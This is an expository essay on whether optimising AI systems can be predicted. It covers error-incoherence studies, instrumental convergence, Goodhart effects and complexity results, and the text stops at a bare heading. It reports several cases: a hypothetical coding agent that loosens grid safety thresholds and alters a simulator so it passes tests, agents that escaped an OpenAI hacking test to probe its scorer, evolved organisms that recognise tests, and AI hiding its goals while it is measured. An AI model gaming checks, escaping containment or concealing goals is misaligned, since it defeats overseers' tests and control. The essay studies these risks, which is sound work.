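Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, 500 software problems and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions.

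Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar. This is their best evidence, because differences in accuracy can't explain most of the gap. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues instead that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one. The pattern would then reflect the questions rather than the models. The critique accepts the correlation, so an observer could still use an attempt's length to predict how consistent its errors will be.

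Telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more. The average of 32 answers has the same bias as a single answer but only 1/32 of the variance, so a model with equal amounts of bias and variance would go from an error-incoherence of 0.5 to 0.03. Averaging is useful for exam questions but impossible for actions that can't be reversed.

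The results for model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and tended to become more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 did not show the increase on the hardest ones. RobertM accuses the paper of emphasising the exceptions, since error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most experiments.

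Hägele and colleagues also include an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. The survey measured opinions, though, and its question about coherence combined having a single goal with not undermining oneself. These are different, since a company can have many goals and still pursue each of them well.

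### A network trained to imitate an optimiser

One experiment tested directly whether a network learns what to aim for before it learns to get there reliably. Hägele and colleagues chose an objective shaped like a stretched bowl in four dimensions:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

The lowest point is at b, and the matrix A makes the bowl curve 50 times more in its steepest direction than in its shallowest. A hand-written program descended the bowl from 20,000 random starting points, taking 4,096 steps of length 0.005 each time. Transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters were trained to predict the digits of each step from the current position. The researchers then used each network to take 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

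Larger networks ended up closer to the minimum, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Because the networks always chose the most probable digit, the variance came from different starting points leading to different end points, not from randomness in their output. This makes the experiment a good test of Flint's definition, with low variance corresponding to a small target set and low bias to a target set centred on the right place.

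The fixed step length makes the result harder to interpret. A program that can only take steps of 0.005 can't stop at the minimum. From 0.002 on one side, it jumps to 0.003 on the other and then back. Final positions from many starting points would scatter around the minimum, so even a perfect copy of the program would have almost no bias and some variance. Variance would eventually dominate however well the networks learned. This may not explain the whole trend, since the networks' errors could have been much larger than this scatter.

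RobertM objects more broadly that the small networks' bias is a poor model of an AI system with the wrong goal, because the networks missed the minimum through lack of ability rather than by optimising for something else.

### What scattered errors imply about goals

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. A commenter on RobertM's essay defends part of this reasoning, arguing that a very capable system with the wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time, because it can identify the action that best serves that goal. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against such a goal.

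The inference has exceptions. Another commenter points out that the best strategy in some games is to act at random, so someone who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often has high variance but a definite aim. RobertM adds that an AI system hiding its goals could look friendly but incoherent while researchers were measuring it. According to the paper itself, bias could come to dominate as models become more capable if developers specify the training objective badly.

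One of the researchers replied to RobertM that some of the writing overstated the implications, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

Inconsistent errors may also have several causes. The essay *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes between losing track of relevant information, failing to look for it, and having the wrong values. To test for the first, it proposes repeating the information just before the model decides. If the model then chooses correctly, it had lost track of information it already had. The essay predicts that this will prove the most common cause but reports no data.

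### Tiny disturbances and repeated instructions

If two runs of a language model start almost identically, how soon do they separate? In a chaotic system, a small separation grows roughly as

separation after t steps ≈ initial separation × e^(λt)

where λ, the largest *Lyapunov exponent*, is positive. If λ were 0.1 per token, a separation of 0.0001 would reach 1 after about 92 tokens. Making the starting points ten times closer would delay this by only 23 tokens, so better measurement would do little to extend a forecast.

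In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for this behaviour in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They removed all randomness from its choice of tokens and made tiny changes to the numbers that represented the prompt. In about 90% of pairs of runs, the two produced identical text for a while, and the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly separated.

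This is strong sensitivity to starting conditions, but it does not follow the smooth growth in the formula, so Jaca and colleagues could not estimate a reliable Lyapunov exponent. They cite a 2025 study by Tomihari and Karakida in which the layers that rescale a transformer's activations kept the largest exponent near zero, the boundary between stability and chaos.

They also limited how many recent tokens the model could use. With only one token, the runs never separated, and with a few, they separated almost at once. At intermediate limits, they never separated, because identical new text replaced the altered prompt in the model's window before any generated token differed. At long limits, they separated after a delay. This is good evidence that attention, which lets a transformer use earlier tokens, carries the disturbance forward.

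These tests used one small model, and the changes to the prompt were about the size of the rounding errors in the model's arithmetic. A large distance between two runs also does not prove that they reach different answers, since a model can solve the same problem in different ways.

Other experiments repeatedly feed a model's whole output back to it with the same instruction. In Tacheny (2025), *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, the outputs settled into a stable region of similar meanings under repeated paraphrasing, but did not settle under repeated negation. The model was the same, so the difference came from the instruction. Someone who can't predict the wording of the next paraphrase may still be able to predict its rough meaning.

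A 2025 study by Wang and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing leads to cycles, whereas Tacheny saw none. These findings may be compatible, because a cycle through several wordings of one idea could count as a single stable region in Tacheny's analysis. That analysis measures similarity of meaning with a separate model and uses chosen thresholds to decide what counts as stable. It also covers a limited number of repetitions, so a loop that seems settled might still move away later.

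## Can the result be predicted when the steps cannot?

Like repeated paraphrasing, the skilful pursuit of a goal can have a predictable result without predictable steps. Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will go at each junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived elsewhere in the city and had to take completely different roads.

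Yudkowsky's forecast gives the final result but not the steps leading to it, whereas an ordinary mathematical shortcut gives both. If a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over once a minute, we can work out that it will show heads after 100 minutes without imagining each turn. We can use the same rule to find which side is up at every earlier minute.

Simple systems can also be predictable in this way. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room near that temperature, although nobody knows in advance when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and how many people come in. A pinball almost always ends up in the hole at the bottom of the machine. But we predict this from the ball's tendency to roll downhill, and the ball gets stuck if something blocks the hole, whereas a closed road would not change the passenger's forecast.

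### A stronger chess player

Yudkowsky is a weak chess player, so he would make the same guess about Garry Kasparov's next move as about a lesser grandmaster's. His belief that Kasparov, the former world champion, is better changes only his forecast of who will win.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work, develops this point using Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. An observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make in any position. A second program, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue is bad news for the observer, because the program has probably found something the observer missed, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably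 a mistake.

Suppose a game contains 40 positions in which one of two moves is good and the other is bad, and an observer who can't tell which is which gives each move a probability of 50%. Deep Blue finds the good move every time, whereas RandomBlue has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so. The probabilities for individual moves don't reflect that Deep Blue chooses all its moves for the same reason.

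Nobody can predict every move of a much stronger player without help, because anyone who could would play just as well by making those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this to programs that design their own successors. Such a program has to approve a design without knowing exactly what its successor will do.

### What the forecast depends on

The passenger needs to know what the driver wants. A driver who secretly wanted Yudkowsky to miss his flight could be just as skilled and know the city just as well, but the forecast would be wrong.

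The driver must also be competent, and competence depends on the city as well as the driver. We usually judge it from past results. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* offers to bet its author's life savings that the chess program AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together, won one. The evidence for such a bet is AlphaZero's record, because humans often cannot understand its moves. Professional players thought that the Go program AlphaGo was making mistakes, and an article from the Future of Life Institute argues that they should have doubted their own judgement instead. That is sensible advice about a program with a strong record, but such programs still make mistakes. AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol in 2016, and the Leela network sometimes rejects a winning sacrifice that its own earlier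 layers had ranked first.

The third requirement is some knowledge of the system's options. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. In a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, the novice may already know the best moves, so even a perfect opponent can't surprise them. *Cognitive uncontainability* also describes how an AI system that is less capable than a person overall could still surprise them by searching among strategies that people find hard to think about.

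Even when all three requirements are met, the forecast covers only what the goal determines. The passenger can predict that the car will reach the airport, but not whether it will pass the cathedral or break the speed limit on the way.

### Predicting without knowing the goal

Sometimes we can predict part of what a system will do without knowing its final goal. An Arbital article gives the example of finding a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity is for.

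*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, help with almost any final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

Alex Turner and colleagues turned part of this thesis into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They study an agent that moves between states, receives a reward that depends on the state, and always acts to get the most reward. The theorem covers what such an agent would do across many possible reward functions.

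A boat reaches a fork in a river. The left branch leads to one harbour. The right branch divides again and leads to two, and the current is too strong for the boat to turn back. The three harbours can be ranked from best to worst in six ways. The best harbour is on the right in four of them, so going right is optimal for two thirds of the rankings. If there were 99 harbours on the right, going right would be optimal for 99% of the rankings.

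The proof relies on symmetry. Whenever the left harbour is best, swapping its reward with that of a harbour on the right produces a reward function for which the boat should go right. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) states the general result. If the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state gives the agent at least as much power for most reward functions. Power here is roughly how well the agent could do from that state, averaged over possible goals. Under similar conditions, actions that lead to more options also tend to be optimal, if each action leads to a region the agent could not otherwise reach.

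The theorem holds only if the boat's captain knows the river and chooses perfectly. More importantly, the theorem's count of reward functions doesn't show which one a real system will have. A captain hired to deliver timber to the left harbour will go left, however many harbours there are on the right. Keeping options open can also be much milder than seeking power over people.

A common objection is that trained systems are not optimal policies, since they make mistakes and may not pursue the reward they were trained on. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore extends the theory to learned policies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites other work that extends it to some sub-optimal policies and to agents that learn their own goals. These extensions weaken the objection about mistakes, but predicting what a particular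 system will do still requires evidence about which goals its training tends to produce.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, an agent might have to choose between a large sum of money and access to a laboratory, neither of which gives it everything the other does. Tarsney expects the claim to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. That makes sense, because an option that lets an agent do almost anything is better for most goals than one that does not.

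### The case that prediction may be impossible

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone can reliably predict the results of running AI systems more intelligent than their makers. In a competition essay on AI risk, they define the *prediction problem* as working out whether a system's actions will lead to outcomes in a chosen target set, such as those in which humanity survives. They consider this problem more fundamental than giving a system the right values, because we can't know that its values are right without knowing what it will work towards.

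Their main argument, apart from one based on computability theory, has two premises. The first is that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation without going through it. The second is that if a fairly simple procedure could predict with certainty whether a system's choices will lead outside the target set, a sufficiently intelligent system could run the procedure on itself. It would then know the result before deliberating, which the first premise rules out, so no such procedure can exist.

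They accept that thinking may be deterministic. Someone who knew enough about a person's brain might predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner. But the calculation would take far more work than the decision, so the person could not use it to save time.

This argument rules out little, as the airport example shows. Before choosing any turns, the driver can predict that he will reach the airport. The prediction doesn't replace his deliberation, because he still has to work out the route. It is also uncertain, since the car might break down. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a person can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking about it in detail, and they conclude that their argument excludes proof but not probable predictions.

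They then give two reasons why probable predictions may not be enough. One is that the stakes are too high to rely on a forecast unless someone can prove how large its error might be, and they know of no reliable way to do this. This standard is reasonable for a technology that might kill everyone, but much stricter than the one passengers apply to drivers.

Their other reason relies on too strong a reading of a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. They take it to show that anything controlling a disturbed system must have the same structure as that system, so a controller for a very intelligent AI system would be about as complex as the system, and perhaps as dangerous. But a thermostat controls a room's temperature without containing a replica of the weather outside. Touchette and Lloyd's work ties control to an amount of information, not to a complete copy of the system. Prediction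 also doesn't require control, since a passenger can predict where the car will go without controlling it.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a better point when they question how anyone would know an AI system's goal. They reject the reply that we can predict AlphaGo's success from its goal without predicting its moves. If "goal" just summarises what a system does, they argue, using it to predict what the system does is circular. If the system learned its goal in training, we may be wrong about what it learned, as with Hubinger and colleagues' maze program. A robot trained to find a red square might paint the ground red once it has access to paint. We would avoid the problem if engineers had written a known goal into the system, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no prospect of such goals in the most capable systems.

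A goal inferred from past behaviour can predict future behaviour, which weakens the charge of circularity. As the red-paint example shows, such predictions are least reliable when the system gains options that it did not have while it was being observed. Yudkowsky's passenger has years of evidence about people who offer lifts to airports, but developers have no comparable record for a new kind of system with new abilities.

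### When the score includes errors

Even if we know exactly what a system optimises, we may want something slightly different. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Suppose each option has a true value and a measurement error, and its score is their sum. The value and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A search examines 1,024 options and chooses the one with the highest score.

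The highest of 1,024 draws from this bell curve averages 3.25. Each score adds a true value and an independent error of equal spread, which multiplies the spread by √2, so the winning score averages 3.25 × 1.41, or about 4.6. On average, half of that is error, so the chosen option is worth only about 2.3. Choosing by true value would have given an option worth 3.25 on average.

The forecaster can correct for this by halving every winning score. Searching more options still improves the result, because a score of 4.6 most likely combines a fairly high true value with a fairly large error. A true value of 2.3 with an error of 2.3 is about 200 times as probable as a true value of 0 with an error of 4.6.

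The correction fails if very large errors are more common. The table compares normal errors with errors from a Cauchy distribution, which has a similar peak but much heavier tails. A Cauchy error exceeds 100 about once in 314 draws, whereas a normal error exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million. The true values are normally distributed in both cases. The table gives the median winning score for the Cauchy errors because the average winning score is infinite.

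| Options searched | Winning score, normal errors | True value | Winning score, Cauchy errors | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 46 | 0.06 |
| 1,024 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 470 | 0.006 |

With Cauchy errors, searching more options produces a much higher score and a worse result. A score of 470 almost certainly comes from one enormous error, and an option with an enormous error is no more valuable than any other. A little searching still helps, since a single random option has an average value of 0. If the true values had heavy tails and the errors did not, more searching would improve the result, because the highest scores would come from unusually valuable options. Predicting the result of an intense search therefore requires knowing about the rarest errors, which are the hardest to learn about from a small sample.

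### Solutions that nobody expected

Errors in real objectives are often loopholes rather than random noise. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects examples from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, an automatic repair system had to fix a faulty sorting program, and its objective checked whether the output was in order. The system produced a program that always returned an empty list, in which nothing is out of order. In another, the objective compared each program's output with target files. One program deleted the target files, and the checking code then gave perfect scores.

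Closing one loophole sometimes led to another. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested mutants in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. When he made the test resemble their normal environment, they evolved to speed up at random, so some of them passed.

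Some of the surprises were successes. Antoine Cully and colleagues searched for ways for a six-legged robot to walk with as little contact between its feet and the ground as possible. They expected it to need some contact, but the search found a gait that needed none, in which the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows.

These researchers wrote the objectives themselves, so they knew exactly what the searches were optimising. They could have predicted high scores, but they had not thought of all the ways to get them. Lehman and colleagues chose these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often searches find loopholes. It does show that knowing the objective and trusting the search to score well are not enough to predict the method.

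### Optimising a learned measure

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) measured how the score on a true objective changes as a system optimises an imperfect copy of that objective. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, which learns to predict which answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one.

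The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When they selected the best of n answers, the results fitted

true score ≈ d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original language model, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, so someone who has estimated the two constants can predict when further optimisation will start to do harm.

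The formula also shows that these errors differ from independent normal ones. For the best of 10, 100 and 1,024 options, d is about 1.2, 1.9 and 2.4. With normal errors, the true values in the table above are roughly 0.93 times d in each row, so the fitted β would be close to zero and there would be no peak. The positive β in the experiment means that stronger selection found answers that the smaller models overrated by increasing amounts. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

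Later work found the same pattern in other methods. Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models trained directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, also got worse after too much optimisation. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that combining several reward models reduced the problem without eliminating it, because the models sometimes made the same mistakes.

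Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this can fail when errors in the reward have heavy tails. A model can then get an extremely high score by giving a tiny probability to answers that the reward enormously overrates, which hardly changes its distance from the original and adds almost nothing of value. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, so the theorem describes a danger for future reward measures more than a fault found in existing ones.

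### A theorem about proxy objectives

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* studies what happens when a highly capable agent optimises a fixed but imperfect objective. In its example, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid, and the agent's objective rewards few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the software still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Designers can rule out any particular trick once they know about it, but the paper argues there are too many possible tricks to exclude in advance.

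The theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that the objective must contain for the agent to avoid catastrophe. The paper calls a result catastrophic if its average true value falls below a chosen threshold. This threshold lies between the value of acting with no information, which is useless but mostly harmless, and the much lower value of skilfully optimising a goal unrelated to what the designer wants. A robot with random controls falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world. The bound is

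information needed ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to achieve if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins. One lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with a probability equal to the average value of optimising an unrelated goal plus half its standard deviation.

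If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective must then contain at least 4 million bits of information about the designer's preferences, or half a megabyte. Developers could easily supply that much. The paper's hypothetical figures are far larger, with terabytes of information for each safe outcome and millions or billions of such outcomes, so that the agent has alternatives when its first choice is not achievable. D can be this large only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, as readable books are among random strings of letters. Safe outcomes may be that rare among all the ways to arrange the world, but nobody has measured this.

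The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. A second version lets an agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Human preferences are more regular than either version assumes. Someone who knows that people don't want Paris to flood can infer that they don't want London to flood either. The theorem gives a clear account of how a catastrophe could happen, but it doesn't establish how much information a real objective would need.

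Another, more encouraging theorem in the paper shows that optimising some imperfect objective to a limited degree does better than acting without information, as long as some uninformed ways of acting turn out better than others. This is true however few bits the designer can supply. But the theorem doesn't show developers how to find the right limit, and tighter limits reduce what a system can achieve. The paper suggests letting agents keep learning what people want while they work. Its main theorem does not cover such agents, and it covers systems that stop learning before release only if they behave as though they were still optimising a fixed objective.

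### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, even though the test should have kept them isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

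Someone who knew that the agents were trying to score well could have predicted that they would find information about the scoring useful. Instrumental convergence supports this sort of prediction. Knowing the objective would not have been enough to predict that they would target Hugging Face, because that depended on what they could reach and what they expected to find there. It also would not have been enough to determine their motive, since stealing the answers would have raised their scores too. Most people would probably have guessed that explanation first.

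The forecast that the agents would stay inside the test relied on a belief about what they could do, much like the novice's belief that a chess program can't knock over the board. The belief about the agents was wrong. Understanding the objective better would not have corrected it, but might have given the designers a reason to check which outside systems the agents could reach.

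## How hard it is to compute where a search will stop

The simplest way to find out where a search will stop is to run it. When the run would take too long, a forecaster needs a quicker method, and complexity theory (the study of how much time and memory problems require) gives reasons to think that sometimes none exists. The difficulty depends on what the forecaster wants to know:

- where *some* local optimum is, whether or not a particular search would reach it;
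- which local optimum a given search will reach from a given start;
- what an arbitrary computer program, which may not be a search at all, will ever do.

### Cutting a four-node cycle

The largest-cut problem is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Suppose four nodes form a ring with links ab, bc, cd and da. A local search moves one node at a time to the other group, and only if the move increases the number of links between the groups, which is the size of the cut.

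If all four nodes start in one group, the cut is 0. Moving a raises it to 2, because ab and da now run between the groups. Moving c then adds the other two links, which raises the cut to 4, the highest possible.

A search that starts with a and b in one group and c and d in the other has a cut of 2, from the links bc and da. Every node has one neighbour in each group, so moving any node adds one link to the cut and removes another. No single move improves the cut, so the search stops at half the best value. Of the 16 ways to assign the nodes to two groups, 12 have a cut of 4 or lead to one, and the other four are stuck at 2.

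Searches like this are always short, because every move adds at least one link to the cut. A network of 100 nodes has at most 4,950 links, so the search makes at most 4,950 moves. If some links count for more than others, a move may improve the cut very little, so this limit no longer applies. The search still can't visit the same arrangement twice, but 100 nodes have 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements. At a billion moves a second, visiting them all would take about 40 trillion years.

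### Finding any local optimum

In 1988, David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined a class of problems called *PLS* ("polynomial local search"), which includes the weighted cut problem. A problem belongs to PLS if there are fast procedures for producing a first option, scoring any option, and either finding a better neighbour or confirming that there isn't one. "Fast" means *polynomial time*, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description.

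*The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the hardest problems in PLS. It involves a row of 2ⁿ squares and a fast rule that sends each square either to itself or to a square further right. The rule sends the first square to the right. A square that the rule sends to itself is a dead end, and the task is to find a different square that the rule sends to a dead end. One must exist because the row is finite. But walking there from the first square might take almost 2ⁿ moves, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead.

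A problem in PLS is *PLS-complete* if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in PLS. *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* (2015) lists as examples finding a locally best weighted cut and finding a stable state of a Hopfield network, a simple neural model of memory. Most researchers believe that no PLS-complete problem can be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

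That belief covers every method, including those that don't work by moving from one option to a better one. But a problem isn't necessarily hard just because local search is slow on it. According to *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022), other methods can quickly solve some problems on which local search would take exponentially many steps.

### Finding where one search ends

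Finding where a particular search will stop can be much harder than finding some local optimum. *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in this class and at least as hard as every other problem in it. One example is deciding which player can force a win in a version of chess played on boards of any size. Researchers widely believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast solution, but this too is unproved.

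Predicting where a local search stops is in PSPACE, because a computer can run the search while remembering only the current arrangement. Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that for some problems the prediction is PSPACE-complete. In 1991, Alejandro Schäffer and Yannakakis introduced a strict way of translating one search problem into another. *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima* (2026) uses it to extend such results to further problems. The translation preserves both how hard the end point is to predict and the existence of starts from which *every* improving path is exponentially long. The result about long paths doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Fearnley and Savani (2014) note in *The Complexity of the Simplex Method* that for weighted cuts, the prediction is PSPACE-complete even if no node has more than four links.

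In linear programming, the objective and the limits on the options are both linear. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make from limited materials. The feasible set is a shape with flat sides, and the simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner, improving the objective until it can't improve further. Because the problem is convex, the corner where it stops is a global optimum. In the 1970s, Victor Klee and George Minty built examples where the method visits all 2ᵈ corners of a distorted d-dimensional cube, but other methods solve every linear program in polynomial time.

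Fearnley and Savani proved that finding the particular solution that simplex reaches with Dantzig's original rule for choosing the next step is PSPACE-complete. They built problems in which the steps of simplex carry out a computation. One part of the problem acts as a clock, and two others act as copies of a logic circuit. At each tick, one copy computes while the other takes in the last result, so the circuit runs on its own output exponentially many times. Anyone who could quickly predict where simplex stops could quickly find the result of that computation.

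The theorem applies only when several solutions are equally good. If the best solution is unique, simplex must stop there, and any fast method for linear programming will find it. Fearnley and Savani's other main theorem holds even when the best solution is unique. It shows that predicting whether a given variable will *ever* enter the solution during the run is also PSPACE-complete. A forecaster may therefore know where simplex will stop but have no fast way to tell what it will do on the way.

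A long path can still be easy to predict. In *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory*, Adler, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2014) studied how hard it is to tell whether the simplex method will visit a particular corner. They constructed an artificial pivoting rule for which this problem is PSPACE-complete. But for Dantzig's shadow-vertex rule, an algorithm can answer the same question in polynomial time, even when the path has exponentially many steps. A long path is therefore not necessarily computationally irreducible in Wolfram's sense.

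### Stopping points of gradient descent

Fearnley and colleagues asked how hard it is to find any point where gradient descent would stop within a bounded region. Such a point either has a gradient of zero or lies on the region's edge, where the next step would only push outwards. At least one such point always exists, and checking a proposed one is easy. Finding a true local minimum is harder, because even confirming that a point is a local minimum can be infeasible.

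They proved that the stopping-point problem is among the hardest that belong to both PLS and another class called *PPAD*. PPAD problems resemble following a one-way path through an enormous network in which every place has at most one way in and one way out. The path can't loop back on itself, so it must end somewhere, but it may be exponentially long. Many problems of finding equilibria in games are complete for PPAD. Given any problem from PPAD and any problem from PLS, a fast method for finding gradient descent's stopping points would let someone quickly solve at least one of the two. That is good evidence that no such method exists. The theorem holds even with only two variables, each ranging from 0 to 1.

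However, the difficulty appears only at extreme precision. For smooth objectives, the bound is 2Cδ/ε² steps. If C and δ are both 1, gradient descent needs at most 2 million steps to reach a gradient of 0.001. Each further decimal place multiplies the bound by 100, so a precision of 20 places raises it to 2 × 10⁴⁰. At ordinary precision, gradient descent solves the problem, however many variables there are. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to expect difficulty in training neural networks, which doesn't require such extreme precision.

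The path of gradient descent can be hard to predict at ordinary precision. In *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2018) trained a simple classifier repeatedly on the same examples in the same order. They designed the examples so that the updates would run a logic circuit, with a weight of 1 standing for "true", −1 for "false" and 0 for a value not yet computed. Deciding whether the first weight will ever become positive is then PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. They proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer.

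In Chatziafratis and colleagues' full construction for the classifier, the weights still end up close to a single point, which standard theory identifies. They write that "viewed from afar", the method is nearly converging. The approximate result is easy to find, but predicting the sign of one weight at every step is PSPACE-hard. The proof relies on carefully chosen examples in a carefully chosen order, so it doesn't show that ordinary training data behave this way.

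### Fitness landscapes that evolution cannot climb in time

Biologists often picture evolution as a population climbing a *fitness landscape*, where height is fitness and neighbouring points are genomes that differ by one mutation. They commonly assume that a population soon reaches a local peak. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) used PLS to challenge this assumption.

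Kaznatcheev studied the NK model, in which a genome has n genes, each with two versions. Each gene contributes to fitness in a way that depends on its own version and the versions of K other genes. With K = 0, the best version of each gene doesn't depend on the others, so any climb takes at most n beneficial mutations. With K = 1, a computer can quickly find even the highest peak. Kaznatcheev proved that with K = 2, finding any local peak is PLS-complete, and that from some starting genomes, every path of beneficial single mutations to a peak is exponentially long. If PLS-complete problems have no fast solution, the difficulty also extends to sexual reproduction, larger mutations, random drift and any other evolutionary process that a computer could simulate in polynomial time.

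A landscape with only one peak can also be slow to climb. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes Kaznatcheev's method of adding two genes to a landscape so that a climb of k steps becomes one of 2(k + 1) steps, assuming the population always adopts the fittest available mutation. Repeating this from a two-gene landscape with a two-step climb until there are 100 genes gives a climb of 2⁵¹ − 2 steps, or about 2.25 quadrillion. From any genome on this landscape, some path of at most 100 beneficial mutations leads to the peak. The population misses the short path because the fittest next mutation repeatedly leads away from it.

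Kaznatcheev developed the argument further in the journal *Genetics* in 2019. The University of Oxford's summary, *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, describes hard landscapes as a maze that no evolutionary process can get through in polynomial time. This would help explain how evolution can keep producing improvements indefinitely.

Evidence from nature is suggestive but thin. Populations of the bacterium *E. coli* were still getting fitter after more than 50,000 generations in constant laboratory conditions. Kaznatcheev acknowledges that they might have moved from one easily reached peak to another, and that as few as 100 beneficial mutations may have spread during the first 20,000 generations. When he wrote in 2013, the largest fully measured landscape covered six genetic positions, far too few to tell whether whole genomes have exponentially long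 climbs.

Later work has looked for the features that make a landscape hard. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) shows that every uphill path can be exponentially long even when the variables interact in a pattern close to a simple chain. *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* (2026) identifies a more favourable pattern, in which every interaction involves at least one of a small group of variables. Biologists could eventually use results like these to decide what to measure.

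### Hard families and ordinary cases

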